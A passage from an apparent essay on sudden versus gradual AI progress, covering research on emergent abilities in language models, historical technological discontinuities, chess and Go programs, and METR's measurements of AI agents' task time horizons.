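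Olsson and colleagues trained models of many sizes and measured how much each benefited from context by comparing its loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th. The difference was less than 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. Since loss is logarithmic, the probability of the correct token was typically no more than 1.16 times (e^0.15) as high at the 500th token as at the 50th before the rise, and about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as high after it. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump. The scoring cannot explain this jump, because loss is a smooth measure.

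Other evidence suggests that the heads caused the improvement. The mechanism normally needs two layers, and one-layer models showed neither the heads nor the jump. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that one layer was enough, one-layer models showed the jump too, and larger models showed it earlier. In small attention-only models, removing the heads eliminated almost all the benefit from context. For large models, the evidence is mainly that the heads and the improvement appeared together. Only about 15 copies of each model were saved during training, too few to rule out a third change that caused both.

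*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reproduced the jump in a simpler setting. The network had to choose the correct label out of five, only two of which appeared in the input. It first learned to guess between those two, which gives a loss of 0.69. Then the loss suddenly fell almost to zero and accuracy reached 99.99% as induction heads formed.

Induction heads show that one internal change can improve a model's predictions across many kinds of text. But the change comes perhaps 1% to 2% of the way through a large model's training, and every model with more than one layer went through it, so users would not see it as a jump between one released model and the next.

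### Models of the same size that succeed or fail

Training begins from random parameters and usually presents the data in a random order. Both depend on a number called the seed. Most graphs of emergent abilities show only one model of each size, so they cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that largely failed and a group that largely succeeded. As size increased, the share of successful networks rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

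A series with only one model per size can make such a gradual change look abrupt. Suppose that the chance of success at five successive sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average over many models rises evenly. But if a developer trains one model of each size, there is a 57% chance that the results will show a single switch from failure to success, and the size at which it occurs will depend on luck. In almost all other cases, a larger model will fail even though a smaller one succeeded.

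Part of the change was abrupt, though. One-layer networks never managed the longer sums, however wide they were, but some networks succeeded once there were three layers. The task therefore required a minimum network size, which was well below the size at which most networks succeeded.

Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train large language models hundreds of times, so they took two existing models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset their final parts to random values and trained them further on news articles mixed with questions from the MMLU exam. They used 80 random seeds for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most of the smaller models scored close to zero. At 10%, the smaller models split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the score for guessing. Above 20%, all the smaller models did at least about as well as guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter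 models already did so at 10%.

A score near zero means that a model had not even relearned how to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the split was largely about format rather than knowledge. The models' loss on the exam questions also formed separate groups, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the split. Their loss on the training data as a whole showed no such grouping.

### Learning where to look

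*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) offers an explanation for these splits. The study used Pythia, a public family of language models with copies saved throughout training, in five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. The four tasks were copying a string, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

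On the copying task, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten did at each of 160 and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned the skill earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between seeds. Within a single model, the probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart. This probability is continuous, so the jump was not an artifact of the scoring.

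At the same time, some attention heads changed from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating it on the few tokens that mattered, known as a sparse pattern. To test whether this change caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the model from just before it. This recovered most of the later model's performance. The earlier model already had much of what it needed for the task but was not attending to the right tokens.

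The researchers studied why the delay occurred, using artificial tasks with a known correct pattern. In one, the network had to predict the next row of a grid in which each cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the row above. With 512 cells per row, it made no progress in 10,000 steps. When they pushed its attention towards the right cells, it began to learn after about 100 steps. Lengthening the rows had made the right cells harder to find, although the rule was no more complicated.

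This may also explain why larger models are more reliable. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head has a separate chance of learning a useful pattern, so a model with more heads is more likely to have one that succeeds. If each head had a 5% chance, for instance, at least one would succeed 34% of the time with 8 heads and 81% of the time with 32. The odds would rise smoothly with size even though each model either learns the pattern or does not. In the Pythia models, however, several heads had to learn patterns that worked together, which is less likely than one head learning a single pattern.

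These are elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether harder skills arise in the same way. A model could learn to copy one string earlier than another, so even copying did not arrive all at once. The 410-million-parameter models used many of the same heads for different strings, so they may have learned the basic method first and when to apply it later.

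### Many small jumps and a smooth average

If individual skills arrive suddenly, it may seem strange that overall loss follows a smooth scaling law. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain how both can be true. They suppose that predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills, which they call quanta. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. The frequency of use follows a power law, so the kth most common skill is relevant to a share of the text proportional to

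1/k^(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. Once a network has learned n skills, the loss that it could still remove is approximately proportional to 1/n^α, which is a scaling law of the usual form.

For a simple example, let α be 1, so that the second skill is needed a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and so on. Assume also that the network's loss is 1 when it lacks the relevant skill and 0 when it has it.

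| Skills learned | Average loss | Fall in loss from the latest skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.071 | 0.010 |
| 16 | 0.037 | 0.002 |
| 32 | 0.019 | 0.0006 |

After the first few skills, each doubling of the number of skills learned roughly halves the loss. Yet performance on the 32nd skill alone would jump from complete failure to complete success while the average loss fell by only 0.0006. Real language models improve much more slowly than in this example. For the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083, which means that doubling the number of parameters reduces the loss by about 6%.

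The researchers tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some far more common than others. In each subtask, the network saw 100 binary digits and had to discover which three mattered and work out whether those three contained an odd or even number of ones. The networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order from the most common to the rarest, while the average loss fell smoothly.

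The evidence from real text is less clear. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens may depend on several skills, though they admit that assuming smooth learning throughout might be simpler. They tried to identify skills by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which parameters affected the model's predictions. Group sizes fell off as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with the theory's prediction of 1.08, but the measurement had an uncertainty of at least 0.2. One of the skills they found, continuing a numbered list, is among those that Baherwani and colleagues later saw models learn abruptly.

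*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model accurately predicts the effect of adding parameters but usually underestimates the exponent for additional training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the idea to derive a scaling law for models that run short of new text, assuming that repeating text does not supply new rare skills.

If the theory is right, forecasters could estimate when a skill will appear from how often it is useful in the training text. A skill useful a tenth as often would need about ten times as much data. But nobody knows that frequency for most of the abilities people worry about.

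### How one change could lift many abilities

The quantization model treats skills as independent, so no single late jump changes the overall loss much. Michaud and colleagues suggest that letting some skills depend on others might be more realistic. Suppose that a model still lacks 1,000 skills, each responsible for 0.01% of its loss. If it learns them separately, each will lower the loss too little to notice, but if they all depend on the same missing mechanism and need nothing else, the loss will fall by 10% when that mechanism forms.

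Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) built a small case of this kind in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*. They trained a transformer on an invented language whose English-like sentences covered 900 things and 18,000 properties, both divided equally into ten classes. Its rules determined which words could go together, so a man could walk but a telephone could not. The network had to produce valid sentences, unscramble sentences, and write sentences containing given words.

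The network learned the grammar in about 100 training steps. At about 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects could go together. Shortly afterwards, its performance on both the scrambled sentences and the given words also improved suddenly, because learning this shared structure had made these tasks easier.

The network took longer to learn which descriptions suited which things, because its training data included only some of the valid pairs. Lubana and colleagues explain this stage with percolation theory, which studies how separate clusters join up as links form between them. If the data link "man" to both "tall" and "walk", and "lawyer" to "tall", the network can infer that a lawyer can walk too. With few links, most words belong to small, isolated clusters, and such inferences do not get far. Above a threshold, one large cluster forms and connects much of the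 class. For a class with E things and K properties, and links placed at random, the threshold is at about

√(E × K)

links. With 90 things and 1,800 properties per class, as in the experiment, this comes to about 400 of the 162,000 possible links, or 0.25%. Four times as many properties would double the number of links needed. When Lubana and colleagues added properties, the network did improve later, as the theory predicts. It did not leap to success, however. Its score on descriptions had levelled off at around 15% and then began to climb steadily, reaching 30% to 35%. Memorised pairs could account for 20% at most.

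A similar gain in today's leading models would require a widely useful structure that they still lack, with the other necessary parts already in place. Grammar and induction heads are not candidates, since models acquire both early in training. A better architecture might also produce such a gain by making many attention patterns easier to find at once. Baherwani and colleagues tried several alternatives to the transformer on two artificial tasks. One learned the first task about ten times as fast as the transformer but did worse on the second, and the others did worse on both.

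Induction heads left a visible bump in the loss curve, so a smooth curve is good evidence against a sudden gain in skills that are common in text. But a model could suddenly gain a rare skill without visibly changing the curve. Olsson and colleagues note that even the emergence of arithmetic would be microscopic on the loss curve. A skill that is rare in text can still be very important in the world.

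### Which of these changes are phase transitions

Researchers often describe sudden learning as a phase transition, but few of them test the claim. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, for example, trained one small model on Shakespeare and reported a transition when its output changed from fragments to coherent words. Physicists test for a phase transition by comparing systems of different sizes. In a true transition, the change gets sharper as the system grows, and the point where it occurs settles at one critical value. A steep curve in a single system is not enough evidence, because every finite system has a somewhat rounded curve.

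Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, made this comparison for modular addition. They treated the modulus as the size of the system and the share of the table used for training as the control variable. Their order parameter measured how concentrated the network's internal activity was in its five strongest patterns. They first tested 13 moduli and ten training shares, with 50 seeds for each combination.

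The change became sharper as the modulus grew, and curves for different sizes crossed at a training share of about 39%. In a second experiment with six moduli, the largest being 397, the crossing was at about 42%, with closer agreement between sizes. The variation between seeds also kept growing with size, whereas it would have levelled off if the change were gradual. Bi and colleagues conclude that a gradual change is strongly disfavoured, though they compared the data with only one simple formula for such a change.

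Bi and colleagues could not determine the type of transition. In a first-order transition, such as the boiling of water, the order parameter jumps. In a second-order transition, such as the loss of magnetism in heated iron, it changes continuously but bends sharply at the critical value. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) argues mathematically that grokking is a first-order transition in the limit of very large systems. Results from the largest systems that Bi and colleagues tested gave some support to this, but did not separate into the two groups expected near a jump.

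This result is compatible with the gradual progress that Nanda and colleagues found. They tracked one network over time, whereas Bi and colleagues compared the final states of many networks trained on different amounts of data. A network can develop a method gradually even if a small difference in the amount of data determines whether it develops one at all.

Percolation is a true second-order transition in mathematics, and Lubana and colleagues identified both a structure that forms and a variable that shifts the threshold. Their case is stronger than most, but it relies on an analogy between a graph and a neural network, tested on one invented language. The jumps in the Pythia models and the splits between seeds do not yet meet the strict definition, because nobody has shown that they sharpen around a critical value as the system grows. Induction heads do not yet meet it either, since they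 formed in roughly the same stretch of training in models of very different sizes.

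## Jumps in past technologies and in game-playing programs

A network can learn a skill suddenly without putting the whole field ahead of its trend. History is a better guide to how often a technology jumps ahead of its trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

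### How often technologies have jumped

The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, then for a measure with enough historical data. At each point, they extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and calculated how early the next advance had come. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it is now 800, it has risen as much in five years as it would have in 100 at the old rate, so the advance came 95 years early. They called a jump large if the advance came at least 100 years early, and robust if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

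Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 (32%) had a large, robust one. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps:

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
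| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing, for weapons | about 500 |
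| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Some famous inventions did not put progress far ahead of its earlier trend. Penicillin did not put the decline in American syphilis deaths even ten years ahead. AlexNet, the network that drew many researchers to deep learning in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, and that trend covered a very short period.

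The measured size of a jump also depends on which curve is fitted to past progress. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships were growing exponentially. But British warships had been growing along a steeper curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and measured against that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 32% is more like an upper limit than an estimate for technology in general. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere took a less selective sample of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judged that 12 had made a big jump. He guessed that about four of the 50, or 8%, had made a jump that would count as large and robust. A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts survey thought the true rate was probably lower, because some entries, such as robotics,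 are whole fields, and a field with many technologies will probably contain a jump somewhere.

Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counted 15 trends in which the rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors went from rising 0.41 degrees a year to rising 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress rather than a return to the old trend.

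### Nuclear weapons by weight and by cost

Explosives are usually rated by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of the explosive. Chemical explosives rose from about 0.5 to 2 on this scale in roughly a thousand years, doubling about every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. At the earlier rate, going from 2 to 4,500 would have taken about 11 doublings, or some 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* fits the trend more carefully and gives about 7,000 years, while its alternative fits give more than 3,000.

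This jump was so large because nuclear fuels hold roughly 100,000 times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones (Grace, 2015, *What's up with nuclear weapons?*), not because of the chain reaction, the favourite analogy for a sudden rise in AI. Grace thinks the chain reaction mattered because a bomb with too little material does not explode at all, which ruled out feeble early versions. A commenter objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible, and that the United States later built one equivalent to only 10 tons of TNT. But that weapon was also small, so it was still far more powerful per kilogram than chemical explosives.

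The cost of the same amount of explosive power, in 2014 dollars, gives a different picture:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Nuclear bombs up to 1946, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Nuclear bombs up to 1946, including development | $111,000 |
| Weapons the United States planned in 2013 | $400 |

By this measure, the first nuclear weapons were no clear improvement. The figures are rough, and those for chemical explosives exclude the cost of the rest of the bomb. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, adds that one aircraft can deliver a nuclear bomb, while delivering the same explosive power in ordinary bombs takes many aircraft and crews. The cost of destroying a city may therefore have fallen much more abruptly than the cost of the explosive.

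### Why large payoffs can make progress smoother

On economic grounds, value for money should change less abruptly than technical performance. AI Impacts imagines guns that become a hundred times as useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres per second. If current guns fire at 100 metres per second, manufacturers will be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much on one that passes the threshold. Bullet speed would then jump, but value for money would hardly change because buyers would pay far more for the better gun.

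Grace gives a version based on timing. If every project gets a little cheaper each year, people will start each one as soon as it is worth the cost, and none will be a big bargain. Suppose a project is worth $100 million and its cost falls by 10% a year. Investors who have been watching will start in the first year that the cost is below $100 million, and will get back at most $1.11 for every dollar. If nobody realises that the project is possible until 20 years later, the cost will have fallen to about $12 million, and each dollar will return about $8.

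Nuclear weapons were close to this second case. Most physicists did not think them plausible until about 1939, so nobody had been waiting for the price to fall. The American government then spent roughly 1% of a year's national output on them over a few years. On Grace's reasoning, they should have been a bargain, yet they cost about as much per unit of energy as TNT. She tentatively suggests that the war made speed valuable, and that the government kept paying for more of it, for instance by enriching uranium by several methods at once, until the bargain had largely gone. Spending can therefore absorb a gain even when the discovery is a surprise, but here it did so only after the discovery and did not prevent the jump in power.

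Superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough, are a clearer example of an unknown possibility. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, or 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at about that temperature. A related material did so above 90 kelvin the next year, and by 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin. Because this rise had seemed impossible, nobody could have invested in advance to make it more gradual.

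Other jumps support the economic argument because they had little value. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Progress seems smoother in what people care about most. The survey found 4.6 jumps per trend in features of products, such as the size of ships, and only 0.7 in other measures.

This argument is only partly reassuring about AI. It suggests that sudden gains in value for money will be limited, but a dangerous ability is just as dangerous if it was expensive to develop. The argument is also strongest when investors know that a threshold exists and roughly what it would take to cross it, and Yudkowsky and Soares believe that nobody knows this about AI.

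### Jumps that someone could have predicted

Some jumps happened because a technology had been improving for years before it could compete. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of ocean liners in 1909. It could fly only a few hundred feet, and crossing the Atlantic required about 1,600 miles. If it had been able to cross, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in crossing speeds. Aeroplanes did not have the range until 1919, when they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

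Missiles went through a similar change. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' record of crossings flew at 288 knots. The first missile with enough range was therefore certain to break the record by a huge margin. Grace notes that anyone following the speed of rockets could have forecast this.

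### Computer chess

Chess programs have one of the longest records of measured progress in AI. Their Elo ratings are calculated from game results, and a player rated 400 points higher should score about ten times as many points as the opponent. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings from 1984 to 2018 and finds no jump equal to ten or more years of progress.

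The largest jump came between the end of 2007 and the end of 2008, when the top rating rose by about 300 points, from 2,935 to 3,238. AI Impacts has described this both as a bit over five years of progress and as a four-year discontinuity. The two figures agree if the second excludes the year in which the jump happened. Part of the rise came from faster computers, which the association introduced just as a new program, Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program gained 120 points at that time, which leaves about 180 points for better software, or roughly three years of normal progress.

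IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in 1997, but a chess program's rating first passed the highest human rating in 2006. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, Rybka 1.2 was then rated 2,902 and Kasparov 2,851. Programs had taken about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level.

Chess ratings rose smoothly in large part because programmers kept improving the software. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, would have played at Kasparov's level on a 1997 personal computer. The programs people actually ran on personal computers did not reach that level until about 2006. Ratings would have jumped if nobody had worked on chess software until 2016 and someone had then written Stockfish 8.

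### AlphaGo and the dispute over Go

Go was much harder for computers than chess. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* dates the first Go program to 1968, and in early 2015 there was still no program that could beat a professional without a head start. That October, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to nil. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one in March 2016, and the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017.

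DeepMind put the strongest earlier program, Crazy Stone, at 1,929 on its own Elo scale and the AlphaGo that beat Fan at 3,140. With a lead that large, AlphaGo should score about 99.9% against Crazy Stone. It also had far more hardware than its rivals usually did. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* notes that programs at a 2014 event ran on laptops with two processor cores, whereas AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan. DeepMind also rated AlphaGo with fewer chips:

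| Graphics chips | AlphaGo's rating | Lead over Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,181 | 252 |
| 2 | 2,738 | 809 |
| 8 | 2,890 | 961 |
| 64 | 2,937 | 1,008 |
| 176 | 3,140 | 1,211 |

Constantin (2017), in *Performance Trends in AI*, observes that AlphaGo's rating rose at most linearly as its hardware grew exponentially. The last 22-fold increase in hardware added just 250 points. AlphaGo had a modest lead over earlier programs with a single chip and most of its full lead with eight, so the largest machine explains only a small part of that lead. The table covers only the hardware used during play. DeepMind also had a large team and a lot of computing power for training, while individuals or small groups had written most earlier programs.

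Yudkowsky took the result as support for his view of sudden progress and put it at least a decade ahead of the trend. Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* quotes the president of the British Go Association, who called it a "large, sudden jump in strength". Brundage himself thought AlphaGo was perhaps a few years early. He argued that forecasters should have expected faster progress once a company put so much more effort, data and hardware into the problem, and that it was unclear whether AlphaGo had beaten a trend adjusted for this. In their 2021 exchange, Christiano similarly told Yudkowsky that such leaps happen when a large laboratory enters a field that individual programmers had led.

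They disagree mainly about which trend to compare AlphaGo with. Go programs improved abruptly when plotted against time, but may not have when plotted against money and effort. Nobody has published a careful version of the second trend, and AI Impacts did not include Go in its survey. People outside DeepMind knew only the dates, so the improvement would have surprised them either way. The economist Robin Hanson also replied to Yudkowsky, in *How Different AGI Software*. He accepted that a single innovation can sometimes make a big difference, but thought that most of the value in a field comes from many small ones.

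### AlphaZero

DeepMind's next Go program, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. In 2017 it reached 5,185 on DeepMind's scale, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee, and it needed only one machine with four of Google's specialised chips to play. AlphaZero then applied the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In chess, it overtook Stockfish 8 after about four hours of training on thousands of chips. AlphaZero won 28 of their first 100 games and drew the other 72. This 64% score corresponds to a lead of about 100 points, or less than two years of normal progress in chess.

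AlphaZero's lead in chess was therefore small, as Christiano would expect in a field where many people had worked for decades. It made a much larger advance in the number of games one system could learn. AI Impacts has not measured that advance, and asks whether anyone had put much effort into achieving it before. But the case also supports Yudkowsky in a way that ratings do not measure, because a general method that began with only the rules took an afternoon to overtake programs built on decades of specialised work.

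### How far ahead the programs are

Stockfish 14, released in 2021, was rated 3,745 on the list that *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* cites, and later versions are stronger. The highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. If the two rating scales matched, Carlsen at his best could expect about one draw in 70 games and no wins. They match only roughly, because the programs earned their ratings in fast games against one another.

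Go players can measure a gap in skill by the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start for an even game. In 2018 the program Fine Art gave Ke Jie two stones and still won. But such programs have strange weaknesses. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading program, using a trick that researchers had found by training another program to beat it.

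People have learned from these programs. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, and found that the quality of their decisions improved markedly after AlphaGo appeared. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar ideas from AlphaZero's chess and showed examples to four grandmasters, who then got better at finding moves of that kind. The programs still play far better than people, but people can understand some of what they do. This gap therefore differs from the one between people and chimpanzees, who cannot learn from human science.

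### Whether general intelligence belongs in the same group

Past technologies provide a useful base rate for AI only if AI resembles them. Sempere started with a chance of about 8% to 10% that a technology will ever make a large, robust jump, and raised it to about 30% for AI. He admits that he did not make this adjustment in a principled way.

A commenter on Sempere's essay argued against following a single measure, because a jump in any important ability would matter. Sempere's starting rate comes to about 0.1% a year. If 20 important abilities each had that chance of a jump, independently, the chance of at least one jump within ten years would be 18%. Real abilities are not independent, since one improvement can affect many of them. This makes the chance of at least one jump lower than 18%, but any jump that does happen may affect several abilities at once.

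AI Impacts considers several reasons why general intelligence might be an exception. One is that intelligence may be simple, so a single discovery would supply most of it. AI Impacts answers that large jumps have been rare even though people have invented many simple things. Another reason is that a company with one human-level system could quickly run a great many copies. But all software can be copied quickly, and a new program usually replaces one that is only slightly worse. Copying could make a jump much more important, but something else would have to cause the jump.

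A stronger reason is that AI's skills are uneven. By the time a system acquires the last ability it needs to replace a person, it may be far better than people at the others, just as aeroplanes were already fast when they gained the range to cross an ocean. AI Impacts replies that people can often supply the missing abilities. Drivers already follow directions from a computer, so driverless cars will not bring a sudden improvement in navigation. But AI Impacts concedes that this does not work for every ability, since a human driver cannot use a computer's faster reactions and that advantage will come only when the computer can drive.

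## The length of tasks that AI agents can complete

Programming and research have no equivalent of chess's Elo ratings, so METR uses a measure called the time horizon to compare AI agents with people. The time horizon has grown steeply but without any obvious jump, and its growth is one of the best-known trends in AI.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks that take people between one second and 16 hours. Most involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result.

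METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the same tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

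chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is one half) and β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which makes β about 0.8. On this curve it should complete 89% of ten-minute tasks, 39% of four-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

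A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster. The people METR timed were new to each problem, as a freelancer would be, so an agent with this horizon can't necessarily replace two hours of an experienced employee's work.

### Growth since 2019

In the original data, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. It may have doubled every four months from 2024, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The paper also found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, such as driving and using a computer, though the horizons there were of very different lengths.

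| Model | METR published its result | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | about 16 hours or more |

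METR's estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is 14 times its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released about a year earlier. At face value, the horizon doubled every three months. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the doubling time could be anywhere from two to four and a half months. METR also changed its set of tasks between the two measurements.

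The interval is so wide because METR has few long tasks. In a January update, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had timed people on only five of them. When an agent solves nearly every task, METR has few failures from which to estimate the task length at which the agent's success rate falls to 50%. The journalist Timothy B. Lee warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the chart might soon be obsolete for this reason. In May, METR began to label all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

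Even people who knew the trend well underestimated it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already considered this forecast much too conservative.

METR replaced the chart in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where judgement matters. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

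### How firm the numbers are

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two testers would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting the attempts in which people failed would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount does not change their growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to its better testers, in which case those tasks are longer than METR's times suggest and the true growth is faster.

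A more awkward problem is that equal ratios of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For AI systems, tasks that take people half an hour were barely harder than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may come from the tasks rather than from faster improvement in the models. This does not explain the later growth, which took place where difficulty rises more steeply with human time.

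### How small gains in reliability lengthen tasks

A horizon can grow much faster than an agent's accuracy. The formula behind the jumps under exact-match scoring applies here too: if a single error ruins a task of n steps, and errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right with probability p succeeds with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the 50% horizon in steps:

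n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | 50% horizon (steps) | 80% horizon (steps) | Success on a 500-step job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 0% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 61% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 95% |

When errors are rare, n is approximately 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Horizons grow exponentially as long as developers keep cutting the error rate by the same proportion in each period. The horizon grows smoothly as the error rate falls, but the success rate on a job of fixed length, such as the 500-step job in the last column, rises sharply once errors are rare enough.

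Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested this reasoning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. To measure execution alone, they gave language models the plan and all the necessary information. The models had to look up the numbers attached to a list of words and keep a running total. As the formula predicts, larger models kept the total correct for many more steps, even when smaller models were almost perfect on a single step.

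Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, though, and it fell further when the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier steps, so the errors were not independent. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering did not. GPT-5, one of these reasoning models, completed more than 1,000 steps in one go.

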